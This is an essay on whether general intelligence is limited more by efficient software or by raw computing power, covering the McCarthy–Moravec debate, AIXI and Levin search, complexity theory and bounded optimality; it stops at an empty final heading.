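# Is general intelligence a matter of efficient software or of raw computing power?

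## The question, the rival views and the basic terms

A machine with general intelligence could handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can. It would need both a computer and a program to run on it, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed since the 1970s about which of the two is the main obstacle. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought it was the program. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

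Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom McCarthy supervised as a student, thought the main obstacle was computing power. In the early 1970s he was trying to get a mainframe, the PDP-10, to see in depth by comparing two views of a scene. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the machine was far too slow to do even that in real time and had far too little memory. He concluded that machines would become intelligent when their hardware matched the power of the brain. In 1976 he estimated that this would take about a million times the power of the computers he had. He held this view for decades, writing in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive.

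The hardware view, a general form of Moravec's, holds that how intelligent machines can be depends mainly on the available computing power. The efficiency view holds that intelligence is a program's good use of limited resources, or at least that how well programs use them limits how intelligent machines can be. McCarthy and others were closer to the efficiency view. In an exchange published by Hanson and Moravec (1998), Moravec complained that they had passed on their indifference to computer power to generations of students.

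### Why McCarthy blamed the programs

In May 1976, Moravec wrote an essay on "raw power", and McCarthy answered it within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He thought existing computers could achieve it if somebody programmed them well enough.

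McCarthy's strongest argument is that a slow computer with the right program still gives the right answer, only later. Moravec estimated that fully processing one picture of a thousand by a thousand points would take the existing machine 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. A newer processor, the KL-10, would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. So if he lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate a machine that saw slowly.

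That is a fair test of an existing program, but it is less effective against Moravec's broader case. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) treats processing power as a means of finding programs, because researchers with more of it can run competing schemes, compare the outcomes and improve on them. A researcher who waits two days for each picture gets through fewer than two hundred in a year.

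Thirty years later McCarthy gave a more general reason. He wrote that computers have plenty of speed and memory, but only the intellectual mechanisms that their designers understand well enough to program. In his view, if a computer needs a great deal of calculation to do a task as well as a person, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His main example was chess. Programs played at grandmaster level, but to beat a world champion by brute force they had to examine some 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. Chess shows that the designers did not understand how people play, but also that calculation made up for this.

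McCarthy's claim about old computers is hard to test because it depends on whether a certain program is possible, and nobody has written one. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allows that the hardware might be enough for reasoning but calls the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

### Programs, compute, data and energy

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. An algorithm, in the strict sense, is the method a program follows, such as long division. Debates about AI progress need a broader sense that covers everything in a system except the hardware and the quantity of data: the architecture (how the parts of a model fit together), the training recipe, the selection of data, and any search procedure the system uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, suggests in *The least understood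 driver of AI progress* that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer because most of the gain could come from better data.

McCarthy imagined people writing the intelligent program themselves, but today they mostly write a program that produces another program. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a modern model is a network of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. During training, the computer feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The model's abilities depend largely on these weights, which no engineer chose by hand.

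Compute is the amount of calculation used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with a decimal point. This total is easily confused with a machine's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes the two because some new methods take few operations in total to develop but still require a large amount of hardware.

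Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) measures training computation in petaFLOP, units of 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A machine that performed one petaFLOP every second would need about 16,000 years to complete it. Companies therefore spread the work over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and finish in weeks or months.

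Training compute is the calculation used to produce a model. Inference compute is the calculation used to run it, for instance to plan a trip. For years developers improved their models mostly by enlarging the training run, but recent "reasoning" systems also improve by working through intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute at each use. Experimental compute, which Moravec wanted more of, is the calculation used to try out research ideas. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development.

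A given result becomes cheaper when either hardware or algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes hardware price performance, the FLOP that a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, the performance that a FLOP yields. Running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, which neither ratio fully captures. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that, by an index that includes both, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

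Data and chips may also be scarce, along with compute and algorithms. A model learns from examples, and Bengio and colleagues report that training sets have grown from billions to trillions of data points. Experts disagree about whether a shortage of good data will force developers to change their methods. Chips are another limit because almost all the specialised ones come from a single company in Taiwan (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026).

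If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, the output of several large power stations. At its full rated speed of 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second, it would complete Grok 4's training in about seven hours. But the power supply can grow only as fast as power stations can be built. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a developer can deploy a capability only if the available infrastructure can support the compute it requires. Better algorithms reduce the compute required, and more power and chips increase the compute available.

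### Two things called an optimisation problem

People often describe intelligence as an optimisation problem, that of finding the best option among many. "Optimisation" can refer to what an agent does while it runs or to what its designer does beforehand.

An agent searches for good actions. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, gives the example of a route planner that tries every route with one turn, then every route with two, then three, until one reaches the destination. With three choices at each turn, there are 59,049 routes of ten turns and about 3.5 billion of twenty. A machine a thousand times faster can search only about six turns deeper in the same time. A good rule of thumb about which turns to ignore may help far more.

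A designer looks for the best program for a given machine. The designer compares whole programs, including some that hardly search at all. For a phone that must answer in a tenth of a second, the best route planner may just look up a stored route. Theorists call a program boundedly optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better in the same environments.

A designer's search is also limited, as Moravec's 1976 essay describes, because the number of possible designs rises exponentially with the number of components. Twenty components with two options each give about a million combinations. A designer who settles them five at a time, in four stages, examines 4 × 32 = 128, plus a few more for the overall plan. This is much quicker, but the result will probably be less efficient than the best design. On this account, evolution and engineering both produce designs that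 work but are somewhat inefficient.

Training a neural network automates part of the designer's search, because a computer tries out settings of the weights where a person would otherwise try out lines of code. "More compute" is therefore ambiguous in arguments about intelligence. It can mean inference compute, which the finished system uses for any searching it does, or training and experimental compute, which is used to find the system in the first place. A program could take very little compute to run but an enormous amount to discover, and McCarthy's hypothetical program for a 1970s mainframe might be one.

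### The definition, the bottleneck and the forecast

The efficiency view conflates claims that need different kinds of support. One is that intelligence should be defined as the efficient use of resources. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* argues for this definition with a thought experiment. If Bill Gates gave you ten billion dollars, you could achieve far more of your goals, but nobody would call you more intelligent. The paper concludes that a measure of intelligence should divide an agent's ability to reach its goals across many environments by the resources it used. Pei Wang, whom Bennett cites, likewise defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources.

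McCarthy himself does not make this division when he defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Matuschak notes in *Rich Sutton* that Sutton, a researcher known for arguing that general methods win out as resources grow, starts from the same definition, so researchers can evidently agree on what intelligence is and still disagree about how to build it.

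The claim about the bottleneck is an empirical one about whether programs, hardware, data or energy hold AI back at a given time. It needs a date because the answer can change. Bennett thinks better hardware made the rapid growth of language models possible, and that the bottlenecks are now the number of examples and the amount of energy systems need to learn. If he is right, Moravec may have been correct about 1976 but not about 2025.

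The forecast concerns whether software or computing power will drive further progress, and it depends partly on money. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and they expect this growth to slow substantially if the investments fail to bring in revenue. Progress would then depend more on algorithms. Someone could predict that outcome from doubts about the finances alone, without any view on the nature of intelligence.

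McCarthy accepted one of these claims without the others often attached to it. His 1976 memo said that existing computers could suffice, but also that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase in power. These views are compatible because more power can shorten the search for a program that doesn't need that power to run.

### What follows if hardware is not everything

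Almost everyone in the debate can accept the weak claim that hardware alone does not determine intelligence. Bennett gets it from a simple notation in which software runs on hardware, the hardware produces behaviour, and the environment determines whether the behaviour succeeds. A change at any of these points can change the result. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) considers whether hardware or algorithms now drive AI and concludes that neither alone is sufficient. Moravec could have agreed, since he too expected to need programs, although he expected them to be easier to find on bigger machines.

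The claim that hardware hardly matters is much stronger than the claim that compute does not fully determine ability, and it needs different evidence. One system that does more with less compute is enough to support the weaker claim, and OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to be such a system. It outperforms the same company's GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including PhD-level science questions, although OpenAI likely trained it with less compute, according to Bengio and colleagues. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the reduction in compute to a smaller model and more effort in the later stages of training. However, this comparison counts only training compute, and a model that reasons at length before it answers moves some of the computation to inference.

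To show that hardware hardly matters, someone would have to keep the software fixed, cut the compute drastically, and find that ability barely fell. The GPT-5 comparison doesn't meet this test, because the software changed and both models needed enormous training runs. The hardware view needs a similarly strict test. Larger training runs give better models, which shows that compute helps but not that it is the main limit, since better algorithms or data might have helped more for the same money.

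## What unlimited computing power would solve, and why real machines cannot copy it

One way to test the hardware view is to imagine a computer with unlimited speed and memory. If computing power were the only obstacle to general intelligence, its owner could make it intelligent straight away. Some problems, such as playing perfect chess, would become trivial. The rules of chess are complete, so the computer could try every continuation to the end of the game. But Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that driving a car would not become trivial, because it is hard even to define the problem a driver has to solve.

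The computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would cover driving, chess and every other task. He first described his answer, an idealised agent called AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000. AIXI's specification takes only a few lines, most of which come from an older theory of prediction.

### Predicting with every possible program

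In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff looked for a general way to predict how a sequence of symbols will continue. His method considers every program that a universal computer (one that can imitate any other) could run, and keeps those whose output begins with the symbols seen so far. Each remaining program predicts the symbol it would print next. Shorter programs count for more. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves its weight.

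Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101. A program that prints 01 forever might take 20 bits, and one that prints these eight digits and then only ones might take 28. The first program has 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, times the weight of the second, so between these two the method strongly favours 0 as the next digit. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more credence. The total weight of a sequence x is

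ξ(x) = Σ<sub>p</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>,

where the sum covers every program p whose output starts with x. It equals the probability that the computer would print x if somebody wrote its program by tossing a coin for each bit.

Hutter gives a bound on this method's total error. The error at each step is the square of one minus the probability that the method gave to the correct next bit. If the shortest program that prints the whole sequence is K bits long, these errors add up to at most about 0.35 × K, however long the sequence is. For a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 347. Each wrong guess adds at least a quarter, so the method can guess wrong at most about 1,390 times. If the sequence is partly random, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, provided that some program could compute the true ones.

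### The AIXI formula

An agent has to do more than predict, because its actions affect what happens next. Hutter's agent works in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action y<sub>k</sub> and receives an input, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r<sub>k</sub>. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible by the last cycle, m. With the subscripts under most of the symbols left out, it chooses its action by the formula

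y<sub>k</sub> = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>.

The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> adds up the weights of all the programs q that might be the agent's environment. A program counts only if it would have produced every input received so far, given the agent's actions, and would go on to produce the particular future under consideration.
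- (r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) is the total reward in that future.
- Each of the other Σ signs adds up the results for every input that might come next.
- Each "max" assumes that the agent will take the best action open to it in that later cycle, given what it has observed by then.
- "arg max" picks the present action for which all of this comes out highest.

In a simple example, one cycle remains, the agent can press a left or a right button, and only two programs fit its experience. The first program is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The second is 12 bits long and gives a reward of 0 for the left button and 3 for the right. Because the second program is two bits longer, it has a quarter of the first one's weight. The right button's weighted reward is therefore three quarters of the left's, and the agent presses the left. If the second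 program gave a reward of 5 for the right button, the agent would press the right.

### What Hutter proved

Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions of what follows the actions it takes converge on the truth in any environment that a program can simulate. He also proved that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, a property called Pareto optimality. AIXI is also the most intelligent agent on a ranking that Hutter defines, but only because the ranking uses the quantity that AIXI maximises. He did not prove what he calls his main claim, that AIXI learns as well as any agent could, though he says he expects it to be true.

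Some of these results mean less than they first seemed to. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that every agent is Pareto optimal in this setting, so the property does not set AIXI apart. Bennett objects that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. With a suitable choice of computer, any agent can be optimal on the related measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed. The choice matters much less for pure prediction, where it adds only a limited number of errors, than for an agent, which may not survive its first error.

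In three of Hutter's own examples, the agent lacks information that even unlimited computing could not supply. In the first, the agent's first action leads either to permanent reward or to permanent failure, and nothing in its experience indicates which action is good. Any rule the agent follows will be catastrophic in some environment. In the second, exactly one of N possible outputs earns a reward. If the right output is an arbitrary string of 30 bits, like a password, any agent may need about a billion attempts. In the third, a robot works perfectly until its battery runs out. It has no time to learn that it should have recharged, so its designers have to build in that behaviour.

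AIXI also cannot run on any computer, however fast. To calculate the weights, a computer would need to know which programs will eventually print the right output. Some run forever without printing it, and no general procedure can identify all of them. An algorithm can produce a series of actions that eventually settles on AIXI's choice, but nobody can tell when it has done so, and Hutter calls the convergence extremely slow.

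### Trying every short program

Hutter therefore designed a version for a finite machine, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, AIXI*tl* runs all of these programs, about 2<sup>l</sup> in total. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate.

A bad program could be chosen because it gives absurdly high estimates of its reward. To prevent this, before the first cycle AIXI*tl* generates every string of symbols up to a chosen length and checks which of them are valid mathematical proofs that some program never overestimates its reward. It discards every program without such a proof, including good ones. Hutter shows that AIXI*tl* is at least as good, judged by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

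Each cycle takes about t × 2<sup>l</sup> steps. For programs of 1,000 bits (125 characters of text), 2<sup>l</sup> is about 10<sup>301</sup>. Searching for proofs usually takes even more steps, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. AIXI*tl* itself is a very short program, so it is an extreme case of simple software that relies on hardware for everything else.

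Leonid Levin had already found a similar method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Levin recalls that it grew out of Kolmogorov and Solomonoff's use of universal computers to define complexity. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the method with two algorithms. If you don't know which is faster, you can run both in parallel, each at half speed, and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

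Levin's search does the same with all programs at once. Since there are infinitely many, they cannot have equal shares of the computer's time, so a program of l bits gets a share of 2<sup>−l</sup>. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version for an ordinary computer. It works in rounds and doubles the total number of steps each time. If the best program has l bits and needs T steps, it gets enough time once a round has about 2<sup>l</sup> × T steps. The earlier rounds together take about as many steps again, so the total is about 2<sup>l+1</sup> × T.

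The factor 2<sup>l</sup> is enormous even for tiny programs. For a 100-bit program, which holds about as much information as thirteen characters of text, the factor is about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that performed 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need about 40,000 years to try that many programs, even if each took only one step. A machine ten times faster could search for programs only 3.3 bits longer in the same time. At the full rated speed of the supercomputer projected for 2030, the search would take about two years for a 100-bit program and two million years for a 120-bit program.

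In theory, Levin's search is still as fast as any other method, up to a constant factor. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes that this factor may be huge but does not grow with the size of the problem. Suppose that trying every possible answer to a problem of size n takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and that a clever 100-bit program would take n<sup>2</sup>. Levin's search has to find that program first, so it becomes faster than trying every answer only when n reaches 115. At that size it takes about 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> steps, or a billion years at 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second.

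In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter later tackled the multiplying factor by adding a search for proofs about how long programs will run, so that the computer can concentrate on the program with the shortest proven running time. According to *The New AI*, this reduces the factor to barely more than one, but the search for proofs adds a fixed amount of time that may again be huge.

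Knowledge is a more practical way to shorten the search. The share of 2<sup>−l</sup> suits someone who knows nothing about the solution. Someone who knows which kinds of program tend to work can give those a larger share, and *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes the method in this general form. If earlier experience raises the right program's share from 2<sup>−100</sup> to 2<sup>−40</sup>, the search becomes about 10<sup>18</sup> times faster. Every 3.3 bits of relevant knowledge speed up the search as much as a tenfold increase in computing power.

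### How far hardware gets in chess

Chess shows the same trade-off in a real problem. Suppose each position allows 35 legal moves, a common rough average, counting each player's turn as one move. A program that tries every sequence ten moves ahead has to examine 35<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup>, final positions. Each extra move multiplies the work by 35, so doubling hardware speed adds only about 0.2 of a move (log 2 ÷ log 35). The million-fold increase that Moravec asked for in 1976 would add less than four moves.

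A technique called alpha-beta pruning saves much more. Suppose the program has found that one of White's moves leads to an equal game. It then looks at a second move and finds that Black has a reply that wins White's queen. It can ignore Black's other 34 replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. Pruning always finds a move as good as the one the full search would have found.

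The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at the moves. The worst order saves nothing, while the best cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root. A search ten moves deep then examines about 50 million positions, which is also a saving by a factor of about 50 million. (An exact count gives twice as many positions and half the saving.) At this depth, one idea about how to search thus saves as much time as about 25 doublings of hardware speed, and it saves more at greater depths.

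Hardware still matters. The chess machines that McCarthy complained about examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. That is enough to look almost seven moves ahead without pruning and almost thirteen with perfect pruning. A machine that examined 1,000 positions a second would need more than a day for a perfectly pruned search of ten moves. Hutter remarks that full-search chess programs play very poorly in any reasonable time, so an agent guaranteed to beat any of them would be practically useless.

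### The giant lookup table

Memory can also replace calculation. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of a child who has learned the multiplication table by heart and no longer needs to work out the answers. Philosophers have imagined a similar table for conversation. It lists every way a conversation between two people might have gone so far and, for each, what one of them would say next. A machine with this table could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and must tell which it is.

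Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, assumes that people exchange at most 10<sup>20</sup> bits before they decide that someone is conscious. A table with a reply for every possible conversation would then be finite, so a computer could in principle pass the Turing test by looking up its replies. But the table would be far too big to build, because there are about 10<sup>143</sup> possible messages of just a hundred letters and spaces, and only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Somebody would also have to fill in the replies, so most of the work would go into making the table rather than using it.

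Complexity theory, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, can describe what is wrong with the table. Theorists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n, such as n<sup>2</sup>, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2<sup>n</sup>. When n is 100, n<sup>2</sup> is 10,000 and 2<sup>n</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks no computer could pass the test has to make a claim about resources, for example that every program that passes would need an exponential amount of them.

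He sees no compelling evidence for that claim, and the human brain seems to be evidence against it. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) points out that people can hold conversations even though the table would not fit in the universe, so the mind cannot be such a table. If the brain is a kind of computer, then a compact program for conversation exists.

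Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that an efficient program for general intelligence might exist but take exponential resources to find. People could then never write it, even though it would run on a modest machine. Evolution did produce the brain, which suggests that the search is not hopeless. Simulated evolution also often finds good designs in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of parts, whereas blind chance would take exponentially many. But Aaronson adds that the theory is nowhere near able to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time to evolve a brain. The brain's existence is therefore weak evidence of how much training and experimental compute an artificial equivalent would need.

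The table also matters for the definition of intelligence. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. Many critics replied that this seems plausible because he encourages people to picture something as simple as a lookup table. They argued that a program small enough to exist would need concepts and an ability to learn and reason, which makes it much less obvious that it would understand nothing. Like supporters of the efficiency view, these critics treat efficiency as part of what separates a mind from a list of answers.

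Aaronson finds the reply extremely interesting but does not endorse it. The reply implies that two systems with the same behaviour could differ in whether they are conscious or intelligent only because one is exponentially larger. Complexity theory can measure the difference in size, but whether that difference belongs in the definition of intelligence is a philosophical question. Someone who defines intelligence purely by behaviour can call the lookup table intelligent while accepting that nobody will ever build one.

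### Would hard problems hold back any AI?

Some writers think complexity theory severely limits what any AI can do. Many useful problems have answers that are easy to check but seem very hard to find. Adding up the length of a delivery route is quick, but finding the shortest route through hundreds of cities may require an enormous search. Nearly all theorists believe that no efficient method solves every case of such problems, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

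*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that hard problems will limit artificial minds just as they limit people. The technology writer Ramez Naam applied the idea to machines that design better machines. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as itself.

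Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, answers these arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He first replies to Naam that the AI could copy itself, which would give a new AI 100% as intelligent as the old one. He adds that Naam's figure is based on a fixed amount of computation, and an AI could acquire more. Improvements with diminishing returns can still have large effects. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and Branwen thinks each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but the total was enough for humans to change the planet.

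His more general reply is that the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Researchers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, by 2007 they had found a route at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Removing that last fraction of a per cent can take most of the computing. Neural networks also work by approximation. Bennett notes that approximation copes well with noisy data and with problems that have too many possibilities for an exact search. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, used networks to estimate which sequences of moves were promising and then searched among those.

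Sometimes people can avoid the hard problem. Branwen's example is a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person. Its owners can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always detect its location. He also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two methods may belong to the same complexity class even though careful programming or specialised chips make one run a thousand times faster.

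This last point is weaker than the others where the difficulty really is exponential. A thousandfold speed-up allows problems about 32 times as large if the work grows as n<sup>2</sup>, but raises n by only ten if the work grows as 2<sup>n</sup>. Branwen's reply relies mostly on approximation and changes to the problem, which are matters of method rather than speed.

A small lead can still be decisive in competition. Branwen calculates that the chess program Komodo, as rated in 2016, would win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. Machines can also outperform people at problems they cannot fully solve. Solving chess or Go completely is far beyond any computer, but a program only has to play better than people to beat them.

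Aaronson sees no reason to believe that people can solve the hardest of these problems efficiently either, and they are certainly no better than computers at factoring large numbers. Where people had an advantage in 2011, it came from noticing patterns. For example, a person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. Given the same statement as a long logical formula, the standard programs of the time tried one arrangement after another, which took an exponential number of steps. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms cannot avoid this. No realistic computer would make these methods practical, but a program that counts the pigeons and the holes needs almost no computing.

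### Better methods still need computing power

These arguments rule out the crudest form of the hardware view, that a big enough computer could try everything instead of using good methods. Few people have held that view. Even Moravec wanted the extra power for researchers' experiments, not for testing every program of a given length.

The failure of exhaustive search does not support McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. It shows that an intelligent machine must use a better method, but that method may still need more computing power than any computer of the time could provide. For example, perfect pruning cuts a ten-move search by a factor of tens of millions but still leaves many positions to examine.

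To settle the question by theory, someone would have to prove a lower limit on the time or memory that intelligence requires. Aaronson thinks there is little hope of this, since mathematicians cannot yet prove even P ≠ NP. The lack of a proven minimum does not show that the minimum is low. McCarthy's program for a 1970s mainframe may be possible, or intelligence may require far more computing power than today's computers have.

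## The best program for a given machine

A method that suits one machine may be useless on another. A search that takes a supercomputer one second could take a phone years. This idea underlies the claim that intelligence is a constrained optimisation problem. Stating the claim exactly requires specifying a machine, the programs it can run, the situations it is likely to meet, and a score for how well things turn out. The problem is then to find the program with the highest expected score. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gave the claim this mathematical form after some forty years of work by others on looser versions.

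### From "good enough" to the best after costs

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people know all their options, foresee the consequences and choose the best. Herbert Simon objected that no organism has the information or the calculating capacity to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives his example of chess, where a complete analysis would cover more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon proposed that people "satisfice", meaning they set a level that would be good enough and take the first option that reaches it. For example, a driver satisfices when she takes the first parking space she finds within five minutes' walk.

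The statistician I. J. Good also pointed out, in 1952, that rational behaviour takes time and effort. Another statistician, Leonard Savage, later gave the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The standard theory requires her to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Good later distinguished "type I" rationality, which ignores this time and effort, from "type II", which maximises expected benefit after allowing for it.

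Simon and Good drew different conclusions from the same observation. Simon's decision-maker stops at an acceptable option, while Good's still looks for the best one but takes into account the time and effort that looking takes. Many economists adopted a version of Good's approach and treated limited thinking as one more constraint on a maximiser. Simon was more interested in the procedures people really use. Only Good's approach leads to the claim that intelligence is an optimisation problem.

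Eric Horvitz brought the idea into AI with a medical example. His 1987 conference paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, describes a computer that monitors an intensive care patient who has trouble breathing. The computer must estimate the probability of a certain condition before it decides on a costly treatment. It can use repeated random sampling, which gives a more precise estimate the longer it runs. But each second of delay harms the patient, so the net value of the answer rises to a peak and then falls, and the computer should stop at the peak.

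The computer could also use a rougher method that leaves out the less important connections between causes and symptoms. Its answer improves quickly at first and slowly later. In Horvitz's example, sampling has the higher peak when the patient is fairly stable. If the patient's oxygen level becomes critical, delay does more harm and the rougher method has the higher peak. Horvitz drew these curves to illustrate the argument and did not measure them. They show that the best method can change even when the computer and the medical question stay the same.

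### Thinking about how much to think

The computer in Horvitz's example also needs time to decide which method to use. Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, and it could require further reasoning without end. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes the problem in the economist John Conlisk's terms. A decision-maker faced with a problem P should solve a larger problem F(P), which takes into account the resources used in thinking about P. But thinking about F(P) also uses resources, so the decision-maker should really solve F(F(P)), then F(F(F(P))), and so on.

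In practice, researchers stop the regress early. Horvitz notes that a designer has to limit this extra reasoning, by experiment or rule of thumb. According to Das, most work that accounts for the resources used in thinking stops at F(P) and assumes this is good enough.

Today's AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, constantly face the same decision. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that such an agent has to decide how much computation, information, money, risk and human attention to spend on choosing its next action. The paper treats many design questions, such as when an agent should stop or ask its supervisor, as cases of this decision.

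### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four standards that a designer might aim for. One is perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the best possible action at every instant, given what it has observed. Hutter's AIXI is an ideal of this kind. No real machine can meet this standard in an interesting environment, because calculating the best action takes time.

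An agent is calculatively rational if it eventually produces the action that would have been best when it started thinking. Programs can meet this standard, but meeting it has little practical value. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

Metalevel rationality, one reading of Good's type II rationality, requires an agent to carry out the best possible combination of calculation and action for each decision. Agents can't meet this standard in practice, because choosing the best calculation is often harder than making the original decision. Approximations to it still help chess programs decide how far to look ahead.

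Their own proposal, bounded optimality, compares the overall performance of whole programs that the same machine could run, instead of judging each action or calculation. The time a program spends on metareasoning affects its results and so automatically counts against it. The regress disappears from the definition because nobody has to ask whether each step of thinking was worthwhile.

### The definition

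The definition separates an agent's behavior from the program that produces it. An agent function, f, specifies an action for every history of observations. A program, l, running on a machine, M, produces an agent function. The same program produces a different function on a slower machine, because its actions come later.

Russell and Subramanian call the set of functions that some program can produce on a machine M Feasible(M). The answers have to arrive in time, so the set excludes functions that M could compute only if given longer. The perfectly rational function is usually outside the set. For example, a program that searched chess to the end of the game would choose perfect moves but lose on time.

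The value V(l, M, **E**) is the average score of program l on machine M across a set of environments **E**, with each environment weighted by its probability. The boundedly optimal program is then

l<sub>opt</sub> = arg max V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run.

A best program for a machine M always exists if M has finite memory. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of these play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

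In this notation, McCarthy and Moravec disagreed about the value of l<sub>opt</sub> when M is a 1970s mainframe. The definition makes their disagreement precise but doesn't settle it, because nobody knows l<sub>opt</sub> for such a machine.

The notation also shows that more hardware can never lower the best achievable score, provided the bigger machine can still run every old program at its old speed. But it does not show how much the score will rise.

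A machine's limits can change which behaviour is best for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, they betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that an essentially cooperative outcome can be stable if each player's memory is limited to a number of states that is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

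Bounded optimality alone does not define intelligence, however. A pocket calculator may already run the best program its chip allows, but nobody would call it intelligent. The definition compares programs on one machine and does not measure how capable the best one is. Russell and Subramanian seem aware of this, because they suggest that AI is the study of bounded optimality for complex environments and "reasonably powerful computing devices". They add that this description may or may not last.

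### Three procedures and a deadline

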